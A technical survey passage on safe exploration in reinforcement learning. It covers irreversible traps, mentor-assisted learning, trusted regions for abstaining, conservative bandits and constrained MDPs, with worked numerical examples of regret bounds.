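Sublinear regret is a stricter goal than asymptotic optimality, because it compares the agent with what was possible from the beginning. Researchers already knew that algorithms with sublinear regret in communicating environments fall into traps if there are any. Cohen and colleagues show that relaxing the goal to asymptotic optimality, which ignores past mistakes, doesn't remove this danger.

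An agent can avoid the danger by giving up the guarantee. AIXI, an idealised agent that plans by Bayes' rule over all computable environments, is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a smaller Bayesian agent that has two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent initially assigns each of these possibilities a probability of 1/2, and assigns a probability of 1/4 to the second action giving 1 from the first step. Its discount factor is 0.9.

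At the start, trying the uncertain action once is worth 0.5875 per step, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore. Suppose it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the action will ever give a reward is now 1 in 103. Another try is worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries the action again. By its own estimate, it still has about a 1% chance of missing a reward twice as large as the one it receives.

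## Learning where some losses cannot be undone

When one action can permanently cut an agent off from the reward, the agent needs to know something about that action before trying it. In Heaven or Hell, no learner can find this out alone, but a mentor who knows the environment can tell the agent. Without a mentor, an agent that can decline to act without penalty may still learn by experimenting only where it can tolerate a mistake.

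### Asking a mentor

Plaut and colleagues designed an agent that can ask a mentor for help at any step. The mentor then shows the agent which action they would take in the current state. The agent starts with no data about the environment, never observes its rewards and is never reset. There may be infinitely many states, so the agent may never see the same one twice, and some states may be traps.

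The agent aims to make both its regret and its number of requests for help grow more slowly than time. Regret is the total reward the mentor would have collected from the same starting state, minus the agent's own total. The mentor and the agent each follow their own path, so an agent that falls into a trap keeps adding to its regret for as long as the mentor would have been doing better elsewhere.

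If an answer applied only to the state in which the agent asked, the agent would have to keep asking forever. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume *local generalisation*, meaning that the mentor's action in one state is nearly as good in similar states. States are points in a space of $n$ dimensions, $\pi^m(s)$ is the mentor's action in state $s$, and $\mu(s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ avoids a catastrophe. For some constant $L$ and any two states $s$ and $s'$,

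$$\left|\mu(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi^m(s'))\right| \le L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert$$

With $L = 2$, copying what the mentor did in a state 0.001 away adds at most 0.002 to the risk.

Whether this assumption holds depends on how the designers describe the states. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the assumption could fail for a description that records only size. A better description would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know $L$ or the full description, but it must be able to measure how far the current state is from earlier ones. Plaut and colleagues compare this ability to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody yet knows how to build.

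### Why a low average risk is not enough

The proof first deals with an agent that only has to avoid catastrophe, a problem that Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, had introduced. Let $\mu_t$ be the probability that the agent gets through step $t$ without a catastrophe, given that it has avoided one so far. Its chance of getting through all $T$ steps is the product

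$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t$$

Sublinear regret is too weak a goal here. If an agent runs a $1/\sqrt{T}$ risk of catastrophe at each of $T$ steps, its risks sum to $\sqrt{T}$, which is sublinear. But over 10,000 steps, that is a 1% risk per step, and the agent's chance of surviving them all is about $2 \times 10^{-44}$. With a risk of one in a million per step, the chance of a catastrophe over the whole run would be about 1%.

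The goal is therefore *subconstant* regret, which means that the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run should approach the mentor's as $T$ grows. Risks add up during a run, but an agent that knows it faces a longer run can compensate by being more careful from the start.

Besides help from a mentor and local generalisation, the agent needs to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that without knowing such a class, an agent must in the worst case either keep asking for help at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

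One such class contains rules with a single threshold. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and a driving mentor brakes whenever the number is above 0.6. The agent knows that there is a threshold but not where it is. This class has a *VC dimension* of 1, which is the size of the largest set of states on which the rules in the class can produce every combination of answers. A threshold rule can give either answer for a single state, but with two states, no threshold rule brakes at the lower number and drives on at the higher one.

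Even this class can be hard to learn if an adversary chooses the states, because the adversary can keep picking states ever closer to the threshold. Plaut and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming either that the states do not concentrate too heavily in any small region or that the class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner. Threshold rules need the restriction on the states because their Littlestone dimension is infinite.

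### From predicting the mentor to collecting reward

Plaut and colleagues prove their main theorem with three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. They start with an agent that only has to predict the mentor's action and is told the right answer after each prediction. For a class of dimension $d$, known algorithms make at most about $d \log T$ mistakes.

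The first reduction limits the number of answers by having the agent ask at random, about $k$ times in $T$ steps, and learn only from those answers. Each mistake it observes corresponds to about $T/k$ mistakes in the whole run, so it makes about $(T/k)\,d \log k$ mistakes in total.

The second reduction makes these mistakes tolerable. In each state, the agent predicts the mentor's action and checks whether the mentor has shown it that action in a state within distance $\varepsilon$ of the current one. If so, it takes the predicted action; otherwise, it asks for help and does what the mentor would do.

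In the driving mentor example, let $\varepsilon = 0.001$. At 0.45 the agent predicts that the mentor would drive on, and it drives on because the mentor did so at 0.4503, less than $\varepsilon$ away. At 0.7 it wrongly predicts the same, but the mentor has never driven on nearby, so the agent asks and then brakes. At 0.6004 it may wrongly drive on without asking, because the mentor drove on at 0.5998. Local generalisation limits the extra risk from each such mistake to $L\varepsilon$, or 0.002 if $L$ is 2, so the total extra risk is at most $L\varepsilon$ times the number of mistakes.

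The agent also makes a limited number of requests from unfamiliar states. If the mentor's answer differs from the prediction, the agent has made one of its limited number of mistakes. If it matches, the answer makes that action familiar within a distance $\varepsilon$, and only about $1/\varepsilon^n$ such regions fit into a bounded space.

The third reduction uses the same algorithm to collect reward. Plaut and colleagues split the regret into the loss from being in worse states than the mentor and the loss from taking worse actions in those states. Roughly, the agent has only a small total probability of going somewhere the mentor would not have gone, and each departure loses at most $T$. Regret is therefore at most $T+1$ times the total extra risk. This step works because the agent never observes its rewards. It behaves the same way whatever counts as a catastrophe, so the bound on risk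 holds for every definition of catastrophe, including one that counts leaving the mentor's path.

With $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$ and $k = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, both regret and the number of requests grow like

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

apart from logarithms and constants that depend on $L$, the policy class and the size of the space. The exponent is below 1, so the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and it asks for help less and less often. In one dimension, a run of a million steps allows about 32 mistakes with an extra risk of 0.001 each. The total extra risk is 0.032, and multiplying by a million steps gives a regret of about 32,000. The share of $T$ rises quickly with the number of dimensions:

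| Dimensions | Distance that counts as familiar | Regret or requests after a million steps, as a share of $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 32% |
| 10 | 0.28 | 53% |

With ten dimensions, the share would take $10^{33}$ steps to fall to 3%. The regret bound also includes a factor of $\log T$, which is about 14 at a million steps, so with ten dimensions the bound guarantees nothing for a run of that length.

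Learning is slow mainly because the agent has to explore so many regions. Irreversible mistakes don't seem to be the cause, since Ortner and Ryabko had earlier proved a regret bound with the same exponent for problems with infinitely many states where the agent can recover from every mistake. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting the agent with a record of earlier data, so that it wouldn't have to cover the whole space with requests.

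### What the mentor has to know

Plaut and colleagues' agent takes an action only if the mentor has just recommended it or has taken it in a nearby state. It can therefore copy the mentor's avoidance. If the mentor at the fork always goes left because they have never seen the reward beyond the loss, the agent will go left too. It observes no rewards, so it will never discover the mistake. Its regret is measured against the mentor, so it is zero even though the agent collects 0.3 less per trip than it could.

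In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) instead compares the agent with the best possible policy and assumes more about the advisor who helps it. The advisor must never take an action that lowers the best achievable long-run reward, and in every state must have at least some fixed probability of taking an optimal action. An advisor who goes right at the fork on one trip in ten qualifies, but one who always goes left doesn't.

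Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers plausible. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters a trap. Otherwise, the agent lets the advisor choose. If the advisor then takes that action, the agent can rule out any hypothesis that implied the advisor never would.

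The agent can therefore do much better than its advisor. In an ordinary bandit, for example, every action is safe, so even an advisor who chooses at random meets Kosoy's conditions, and the agent still learns to pick the best arm.

Kosoy measures time by the planning horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The bound on regret grows as the horizon to the power $3/4$, and the bound on the number of choices left to the advisor grows as the horizon to the power $1/4$. For a horizon of a million, the bounds are about 32,000 and 32, ignoring constant factors. Those factors can be large, since with $N$ hypotheses both bounds include a factor of $N^{1.5}$, which is 1,000 for a hundred hypotheses. The result also requires a finite number of states.

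An agent can get help without relying on anyone's judgement if it can see where its plans would lead. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (2019), Maillard, Mann and colleagues let the agent choose a policy and request a roll-out, a trial run that doesn't move the agent itself. An accurate simulator could provide these roll-outs. At the fork, one roll-out through the corridor would reveal the reward at the end, even if no mentor had ever been there.

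Their algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, by a measure they call active regret, and needs only about $\log T$ steps of roll-outs in a large class of environments with traps. But both bounds depend on how harmful an irreversible action can be in the particular environment. Plaut and colleagues point out that in the worst case, regret and the number of roll-outs are both linear in $T$. This result, too, assumes finitely many states.

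### Respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, assume much less about the environment. It may depend on the agent's whole history and never repeat a state, as long as it belongs to a countable set of models that the agent considers possible. The mentor may be any policy from another countable set. The guarantees are also weaker. The agent's expected future reward eventually at least matches what the mentor could get from the agent's current position, and its probability of asking for help goes to zero, but Cohen and Hutter give no rate for either. This benchmark alone wouldn't keep the agent out of traps, because a mentor who took over in a trap would do badly too.

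The protection comes from pessimism. The agent collects its most probable models of the world until their combined probability reaches $\beta$, say 95%, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. It tends to ask the mentor when the mentor might do much better than this worst case, and it always asks when every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

For any event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident, the agent's models include one that matches the true environment until the event happens and gives no reward afterwards. Until then, this model predicts the same observations as the true one, so evidence can't lower its probability relative to the true one's. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the model stays in the set that the agent considers. Any plan that would immediately cause the event then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the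 agent chooses something else or asks for help.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent ever being the first to cause the event $E$ is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the agent's initial belief in the true environment, and $c_E$ is its initial belief in the bad model divided by $w(\mu)$. If both are 0.01, limiting the risk to 1% takes a $\beta$ of 0.999999. Observing the mentor for a long time first would raise the agent's belief in the true environment and make the condition easier to meet. The designers don't need to describe the accident or even think of it, as long as the agent's models are rich enough to detect it.

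The theorem also covers good events. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never try something beneficial unless the mentor has tried it first. Once the mentor has, the agent may do it more often than the mentor does. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 0.5, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

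The agent is an idealisation, since nobody can compute its beliefs for such a broad set of models.

### Abstaining when there is nobody to ask

Plaut and colleagues end by asking whether an agent could learn caution without a mentor, as someone might from a serious but survivable case of food poisoning. Liaw and Plaut (2026) study a simple version of this problem in *Learning When Not to Learn*. At each step, the agent sees an input and either abstains or commits. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0. Committing means following a policy that already works in familiar situations, and its reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The agent sees the reward for committing only when it commits.

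Inputs are points in $n$ dimensions. The origin represents the most familiar situation, where committing has a positive expected reward, and inputs further from the origin are less familiar. The expected reward from committing differs between any two inputs by at most $L$ times the distance between them, so nearby inputs have similar expected rewards.

Standard bandit algorithms can fail on the first step, because they try each action at least once whatever the input. Suppose $L = 1$ and committing on an input $x$ pays $1 - |x|$. The inputs follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails fall so slowly that the average distance from the origin is infinite. Inputs 100 to 1,000 from the origin add about 1.5 to the expected loss from the first commitment, inputs 1,000 to 10,000 away add about another 1.5, and each further tenfold range adds about the same amount. The expected regret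 is therefore infinite after one step.

The loss on any run is finite, but no later gain can make up for an infinite expected loss. Waiting a fixed number of steps before the first blind try doesn't help, and neither does making that try with a fixed probability below 1. The agent has to take the input into account before it experiments.

Even a cautious agent can't succeed if every input is too unfamiliar. Suppose every input in a run of $T$ steps is at distance $T$ from the origin. Committing might give a reward of 1 on every input, or it might give $1 - LT$. With $L = 1$ and 1,000 steps, a single try loses 999 in the bad case, while never trying forgoes a total reward of 1,000 in the good case. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in this setting.

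The agent's position resembles Heaven or Hell, except that the agent isn't trapped after the loss. It can go back to abstaining at the next step, but it can't earn back the 999 in the steps that remain. A long enough run could make up for any fixed loss, so whether a loss is irreparable in this model depends on the length of the run. In the second example, the possible loss grows with the run, so a longer run doesn't help the agent.

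### A trusted region

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm experiments only within a *trusted region*, a ball around the origin with radius $\ln T$. It always abstains outside this region, apart from the corners of bins that straddle the edge. It divides the region into bins of width $w = T^{-1/(n+2)}$ and keeps an average of the rewards from committing in each one. The agent commits in a bin until

$$\hat\mu_B + \gamma(k_B) + L\sqrt{n}\,w < 0$$

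where $\hat\mu_B$ is the average reward so far and $\gamma(k_B)$ is a margin of error that shrinks as the number of commitments $k_B$ grows. The last term is the most that the expected reward can vary within the bin. Once the inequality holds, the agent never commits in that bin again. It is thus optimistic inside the region, where it gives each bin the benefit of the doubt, and pessimistic outside it.

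With Cauchy inputs in one dimension and a run of a million steps, the trusted region extends 13.8 from the origin and the bins are 0.01 wide. Suppose again that the reward for committing is $1 - |x|$, now with noise of standard deviation 1, so the agent should commit only within a distance of 1. A bin at distance 11, where committing loses 10 on average, receives about 26 inputs, and the agent typically closes it after two tries. At distance 2, where the average loss is 1, a bin receives about 640 inputs and closing it takes about 115 tries. At distance 1.1, closing a bin would take almost 14,000 tries, but it receives only about 1,400 inputs, so the agent keeps committing there until the run ends and loses about 0.1 each time on average.

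The worst losses end soonest, and a bad bin stays open for long only if its losses are small or its inputs are rare. Liaw and Plaut prove that expected regret is at most the sum of two terms, ignoring constants. The first covers the regret from learning inside the region and equals $T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}$ multiplied by $(\ln T)^{n+1}$ and by $L + \sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ measures the noise. The second covers the gains that the agent may miss outside the region and equals $T$ times the probability that an input lies at least $\ln T$ from the origin. Both terms grow more slowly than $T$ if the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

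The guarantee is weak for short runs. An agent that always abstains has a regret of at most $T$, and ignoring constants, the first term alone exceeds $T$ in one dimension until about 24 million steps. The second term falls slowly if unfamiliar inputs are common. For the Cauchy distribution, 4.6% of inputs lie outside the region in a run of a million steps and 2.3% in a run of a trillion. The algorithm must also be given $L$ and the amount of noise. If the true $L$ is larger than the value given, the agent may close a bin that contains good inputs.

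The algorithm did much better in simulations than these bounds guarantee. Liaw and Plaut ran it for up to 500,000 steps in one dimension and compared it with a standard UCB method for inputs of this kind. Both did well when committing gave a reward of 1 for every input. They also did well when the reward for committing was $1 - |x|$ and the inputs followed a normal distribution, because inputs very far from zero almost never appeared. With Cauchy inputs, the UCB method had enormous losses, while the cautious algorithm learned where to commit.

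### What the cautious agent gives up

The test allows for variation within a bin, so the agent closes the bin only when committing looks harmful even on its best input. With probability at least $1 - 1/T$, no closed bin contains an input on which committing would have been beneficial.

The agent has no such evidence about inputs outside the trusted region. If committing gives a reward of 1 everywhere, abstaining there is a mistake, and with Cauchy inputs it forgoes about 46,000 in reward over a million steps. If committing gives a reward of $1 - |x|$, abstaining is right, because each commitment there would lose at least 12.8, with no upper limit. The agent can't safely tell these cases apart, so its caution is reasonable even when it turns out to be mistaken.

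This avoidance need not be permanent if the agent keeps running. An agent that doesn't know how long its run will be can assume a short one, then restart with the assumed length doubled each time it reaches the end. The trusted region grows with each restart, but very slowly. An input at distance 20 falls inside it only when the assumed length reaches about 485 million steps, and one at distance 30 only at about 11 trillion.

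Good results near the edge could justify expanding the region sooner. If committing at a point on the edge has an expected reward of 0.5 and $L$ is 1, committing anywhere within 0.5 of that point can't have a negative expected reward. Liaw and Plaut suggest using this information, but their algorithm doesn't, so the agent stays inside the same region for the whole run even if every try at the edge has earned a positive reward.

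## Limits on losses while learning

Liaw and Plaut's agent limits its losses by staying out of unfamiliar situations. A designer can instead let the agent try anything and cap how much it may lose while it learns. This requires a *baseline policy*, a known and acceptable way of acting that the agent can fall back on. For a company testing new versions of its website, the baseline is the current version.

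Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, studied such a cap for bandits. One arm is the baseline, with an average reward of $\mu_0$. After every round $t$, the average rewards of the arms pulled so far must satisfy

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu(a_s) \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the baseline's reward that the learner may give up. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the company can never be more than 10% behind what the old website would have earned. The difference between the two sides is the learner's budget. Each pull of the baseline adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to it, and each pull of an arm worth less than $(1-\alpha)\mu_0$ reduces it.

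### Saving up for a risky try

At the fork, let Left be the baseline, worth 0.1 per trip, and let $\alpha$ be 0.1. The agent must average at least 0.09 per trip, so each trip to the left adds 0.01 to its budget. Suppose it knows that Right starts with a loss of 0.5 but doesn't know what comes after. In the worst case, a trip to the right uses up 0.59 of the budget, which is the loss plus the 0.09 that the agent should have earned. The agent therefore goes left 59 times and right on the 60th trip. It then finds that Right is worth 0.4 and keeps going there.

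The agent loses 0.3 on each trip it waits, or 17.7 in total. With $\alpha = 0.05$, it has to wait 119 trips and loses 35.7. With $\alpha = 0$, trips to the left add nothing to the budget, so the agent never goes right.

Noise increases the losses from exploring, because a single pull no longer reveals an arm's average reward. Wu and colleagues propose Conservative UCB, which first picks the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, as UCB does. Before pulling that arm, the learner checks its budget, valuing every pull of a new arm at that arm's *lower* confidence bound. If the budget might go below zero, the learner pulls the baseline instead.

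Suppose the baseline gives an average reward of 0.5 and a single new arm gives 0.6, with noise of standard deviation 1 and $\alpha = 0.1$. After $n$ pulls of the new arm, the confidence bounds lie $\sqrt{L/n}$ on either side of its observed average, where $L$ grows very slowly and is about 10 if the learner accepts a 5% risk of error. If the observed average is 0.6, the learner can count on a total reward of $0.6n - \sqrt{10n}$ from these pulls and needs $0.45n$. The shortfall, $\sqrt{10n} - 0.15n$, peaks at 16.7 after 111 pulls. Each baseline pull gives 0.05 more than required, so covering this shortfall takes about 333 baseline pulls, which add 33 to regret. The shortfall then shrinks as the estimate becomes more certain, and it reaches zero after 444 pulls of the new arm.

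For $K$ new arms and $n$ rounds, Wu and colleagues prove that regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}$$

The first term is the usual worst-case regret of UCB. The second is the extra regret from the limit, and it hardly grows with time. It also shrinks if the baseline is nearly as good as the best arm, because pulling the baseline then loses little reward.

A learner that saves up first and explores afterwards does much worse. It needs a budget large enough to cover the most that UCB could lose over the whole run. If that were 300, saving 0.05 per round would take 6,000 rounds. The regret bound for this scheme is the usual one multiplied by $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is 20 in the example.

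No learner can avoid the extra regret entirely. If a learner meets the limit whatever the new arms are worth, and the run is long enough, then for some set of arms its expected regret is at least about

$$\max\left\{\frac{K}{51.5\,\alpha\mu_0},\ \frac{\sqrt{Kn}}{7.2}\right\}$$

With four new arms, a baseline of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, the second term is 28. The first term exceeds it only when $\alpha$ is below about 0.6%, and reaches 155 at 0.1%. By this bound, only a very strict limit must raise regret above the level of ordinary exploration. The bound holds even if the learner needs to meet the limit only at the end of the run.

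### Showing people two options

*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) tests a similar limit on learners that show a user two items and see only which one the user prefers. An item's score is its probability of beating the best item. The learner adds up the score of the better item in each pair, and this total must stay above $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's total.

The main experiment simulated 50 problems of 10,000 rounds, with 50 items to choose from in each round and $\alpha = 0.05$. About 14% of the items were better than the baseline. An unconstrained learner's safety ratio, its total score divided by the baseline's, fell to 0.839 on average and stayed below the required 0.95 for roughly the first hundred rounds. The constrained learner's ratio never fell below 0.991, but it had 1.39 times the unconstrained learner's regret. Always choosing the baseline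 was also safe, but had 3.5 times the constrained learner's regret. In a second experiment, with a more general model of preferences and $\alpha = 0.02$, the constrained learner had 2.69 times the regret of the unconstrained one.

These learners used settings tuned on other simulated problems, outside the range that the theorems cover, so the evidence for their safety here is experimental. The safety ratio also ignores the worse item in each pair. This helps the learner, because showing the baseline next to itself would produce a random choice and no information. When its budget is low, the learner shows the baseline next to an item it is unsure about, which keeps the score up and still provides data. The user may see some poor items, but in those rounds the baseline is always beside them.

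### When the baseline does not refill the budget

In a bandit, the agent can stop losing reward by going back to the baseline arm. With states, exploration may leave it somewhere the baseline policy does badly. Suppose the path gives a reward of 1 per step, and a pit always takes 50 steps to climb out of. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the agent adds 0.1 to its budget with each step on the path. In the pit it earns nothing and uses up 0.9 of the budget per step, even if it returns to the baseline policy as soon as it lands. One jump into the pit therefore uses up 45, which takes 450 steps on the path to build up.

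Before trying a new policy, the agent therefore has to estimate how long that policy could keep it in poor states. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) adapts UCRL2 to do this. Before each episode, the algorithm finds the optimistic policy, as UCRL2 does, then calculates the lowest total reward that this policy and all earlier ones could plausibly produce. It follows the optimistic policy only if that total would stay above the limit.

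The limit applies to expected rewards. Nobody could guarantee it for the rewards the agent actually receives, because even the best policy can produce low rewards by chance.

Regret over $T$ steps still grows with $\sqrt{T}$, as it does for UCRL2. However, the bound on the time spent on the baseline also grows with $\sqrt{T}$, whereas in a bandit it hardly grows. In simulations of a shop managing its stock, the baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy earned 0.603. Ordinary UCRL2 often broke the limit during the first 15,000 steps. The conservative version never did, but it followed the baseline for longer at the start when $\alpha$ was smaller.

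Garcelon and colleagues also need a stronger assumption than UCRL2 does, namely that every policy eventually reaches every state. This excludes traps and any state where the agent could choose to stay. They leave open whether a conservative learner can do without this assumption.

If the pit's walls are too smooth to climb, no amount of reward earned beforehand can make up for staying there forever. But in a run of known length, the limit would let the agent jump in once nine tenths of the run were over, since it would already have earned 90% of the baseline's total. A limit on total losses therefore doesn't by itself prevent irreversible ones.

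The problem is easier if the agent starts every episode from the same state, because the baseline then refills the budget in each new episode, much as in a bandit.

### Keeping harm separate from reward

The limits so far concern reward, so a large enough gain can pay for any loss. A *constrained MDP* has a separate cost $c$, such as injuries or energy use, with its own limit $C$. Over episodes of $H$ steps, the agent looks for the policy that solves

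$$\max_\pi\ E_\pi\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_\pi\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_h\right] \le C$$

At the fork, the pain on the right could count as a cost of 0.5, separate from the reward of 0.9. Left has a reward of 0.1 and no cost. If the expected cost per trip may be at most 0.3, the best policy goes right with probability 0.6 on each trip.

An agent that doesn't know the costs needs a baseline policy that is strictly safe, with an expected cost $C_b$ below $C$. The difference $C - C_b$ is its slack. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, present an algorithm that uses this slack to explore without breaking the limit:

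1. From its data, the agent estimates what each action pays, what it costs and where it leads.
2. It adds a margin to every cost, which is larger for actions it has seldom tried.
3. It adds a bonus to every reward, which is also larger for those actions.
4. It considers every plausible account of where actions lead, and picks the policy with the highest inflated reward among those whose inflated cost stays within $C$.

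At first the margins are so large that even the baseline may fail the test, so the agent follows the baseline for a set number of episodes. The bonus has to be about $H/(C-C_b)$ times as large as the margin, because otherwise the pessimistic cost estimates would keep the agent from trying the actions it most needs to try. With high probability, every policy the agent follows has an expected cost within the limit.

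### What slack is worth

A simplified calculation shows why regret depends on the slack. Suppose the margins add $m$ to the estimated cost of every policy. The best safe policy may really cost $C$, so it now appears to cost $C + m$ and fails the test. The agent can still use it if it follows the baseline in a share $\lambda$ of episodes, where

$$C + m - \lambda\,(C - C_b) \le C, \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda \ge \frac{m}{C - C_b}$$

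The agent has to follow the baseline all the time until $m$ is smaller than the slack, and some of the time after that. If $m$ is $10/\sqrt{k}$ in episode $k$, halving the slack has these effects:

| | Slack of 0.4 | Slack of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes before the agent can explore | 625 | 2,500 |
| Share of baseline play at episode 10,000 | 25% | 50% |
| Total baseline play in a million episodes | 49,400 | 97,500 |

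Halving the slack quadruples the opening phase and nearly doubles the total. The bounds that Bura and colleagues prove have the same form. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ episodes, and ignoring logarithms, the opening phase is of order $S^2AH^4/(C-C_b)^2$, and regret is of order

$$\frac{S H^3 \sqrt{AK}}{C - C_b}$$

The most cautious baseline available is not necessarily the best choice. The calculation holds the baseline's reward fixed, but a riskier baseline usually earns more, so each episode spent on it loses less. In simulations by Bura and colleagues, baselines closer to the limit led to somewhat lower regret.

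*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first algorithm to combine regret of order $\sqrt{K}$ with no violations when the agent doesn't know where actions lead. Its regret bound also has the slack in the denominator. When Bura and colleagues ran the algorithm, it was so pessimistic that it kept to the baseline for very long stretches. Their own algorithm improves the bound by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$.

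*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reduced the regret bound by a further factor of $\sqrt{H}$, or about 5.5 for episodes of 30 steps. Bura and colleagues had set the margins as if the future cost could always be as high as $H$, while Yu and colleagues based theirs on how much it varies. They also fixed a gap in the earlier proof, which assumed the margins never grow, though they sometimes could. Over 200,000 simulated episodes, the new version had lower regret than DOPE, and neither broke the limit.

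### Violations that cancel

Suppose the limit on expected cost is 1 per episode, and an agent alternates between policies with expected costs of 1.5 and 0.5. Its average cost is 1, but it breaks the limit in every second episode. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of counting this. *Weak regret* adds up the differences from the limit, so the good episodes cancel the bad ones and the total is zero. *Strong regret* adds up only the violations, which total 250 after a thousand episodes. Weak regret also lets an unsafe policy's extra reward cancel a cautious policy's shortfall, while strong regret counts only the shortfall.

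Letting gains cancel losses is reasonable for a website's revenue, since last week's surplus can pay for this week's test. It makes little sense for accidents because, as Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, avoiding a collision doesn't repair an earlier crash.

Many practical algorithms, called primal-dual methods, tend to alternate in this way. They penalize each unit of cost and look for policies with a high reward after the penalty. The penalty rises when a policy breaks the limit and falls when a policy stays below it, so the agent can swing between too much risk and too much caution. In a small random problem that Müller and colleagues simulated, the standard method kept breaking the limit throughout the run, although its average was good.

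They damped the swings by adding terms that favor more random policies and smaller Lagrange multipliers. This produced the first efficient primal-dual method proven to have strong regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes, $K$. The bound is of order $K^{0.93}$. At that rate, reducing the average violation tenfold would take about $10^{14}$ times as many episodes. The method did much better than this bound in simulations, with settings chosen by experiment. Methods based on linear programming achieve a bound of order $\sqrt{K}$, but they are harder to use on large problems.

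Even zero strong regret for costs doesn't rule out accidents, because the limit applies to a policy's expected cost. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, a policy that crashes in one episode out of a hundred always meets the limit.

### The price of zero violation

Stradi and colleagues compare three levels of strictness. If total violations may grow with $\sqrt{K}$, the learner needs no baseline policy and its regret bound doesn't depend on the slack. The learner must know a strictly safe policy from the start if it has to stay within the limit in every episode. If such a policy exists but the learner has to find it, total violations can stay below a constant, however long the run. Liu and colleagues earlier proved a constant bound for a similar case, but they let episodes under the limit offset episodes over it.

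Stradi and colleagues also prove that the regret must depend on the slack if violations grow more slowly than $\sqrt{K}$. Let $\rho$ be the largest slack of any policy. A learner that keeps violations this low in one environment must, with probability close to three quarters, have regret of order at least $\sqrt{K}/\rho$ in another. Both environments have a single state, so the difficulty doesn't come from having to move between states.

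A rough example gives the same growth rate. Suppose the average loss per episode from a rewarding option is either exactly the limit or 0.001 above it, and a million noisy episodes are barely enough to tell which. With a slack of 0.1, a learner must play safe about 1% of the time to stay within the limit in the second case. Since it can't tell the cases apart, it must do the same in the first case, where those 10,000 safe episodes are unnecessary. With a slack of 0.05, the number rises to 20,000. A learner that may exceed the limit by 1,000 in total could use the option every time.

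### When a limit delays recovery and when it forbids it

If the limit applies to expected cost and the baseline's expected cost is below it, the agent never has to give up an option completely. It can follow the baseline in most episodes and try the option in a few. Suppose the maximum cost per episode is 10, the limit is 1 and the baseline's expected cost is 0.6. Even if an untested policy had the maximum cost, the agent could follow it with a probability of 4% from the first episode. Stradi and colleagues' algorithm chooses its opening policy this way. If the baseline's expected cost were 0.8, the probability would drop to about 2%. An early loss may keep the probability low for longer, but later tries can still correct a mistaken estimate. The budget in a conservative bandit works similarly, because it keeps growing while the agent follows the baseline.

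A limit on losses can prevent recovery if it leaves no slack. If $\alpha$ is zero, or the baseline already loses as much as the limit allows, the agent can't even once try an option that might be worse. A rule about single outcomes can have the same effect, because the agent can't satisfy it by trying the option with only a small probability. The same problem arises for algorithms that must certify each state as safe before the agent enters it. In each case, the agent may miss a safe option because it isn't allowed to test it.

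The agent may also have slack but lack the kind of evidence its safety test requires. Deb and colleagues constructed a problem like this, in which the evidence comes from comparisons between items. A standard safety test for conservative bandits requires a lower bound on how good the displayed items are, but comparisons reveal only how much better one item is than another. More comparisons may therefore never make the bound tight enough. Regret then grows in proportion to time, even if the learner knows exactly how good the baseline is. Deb and colleagues' learners avoid this by testing safety with differences between items, which comparisons can measure.

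## Safe sets that grow and regions they never reach

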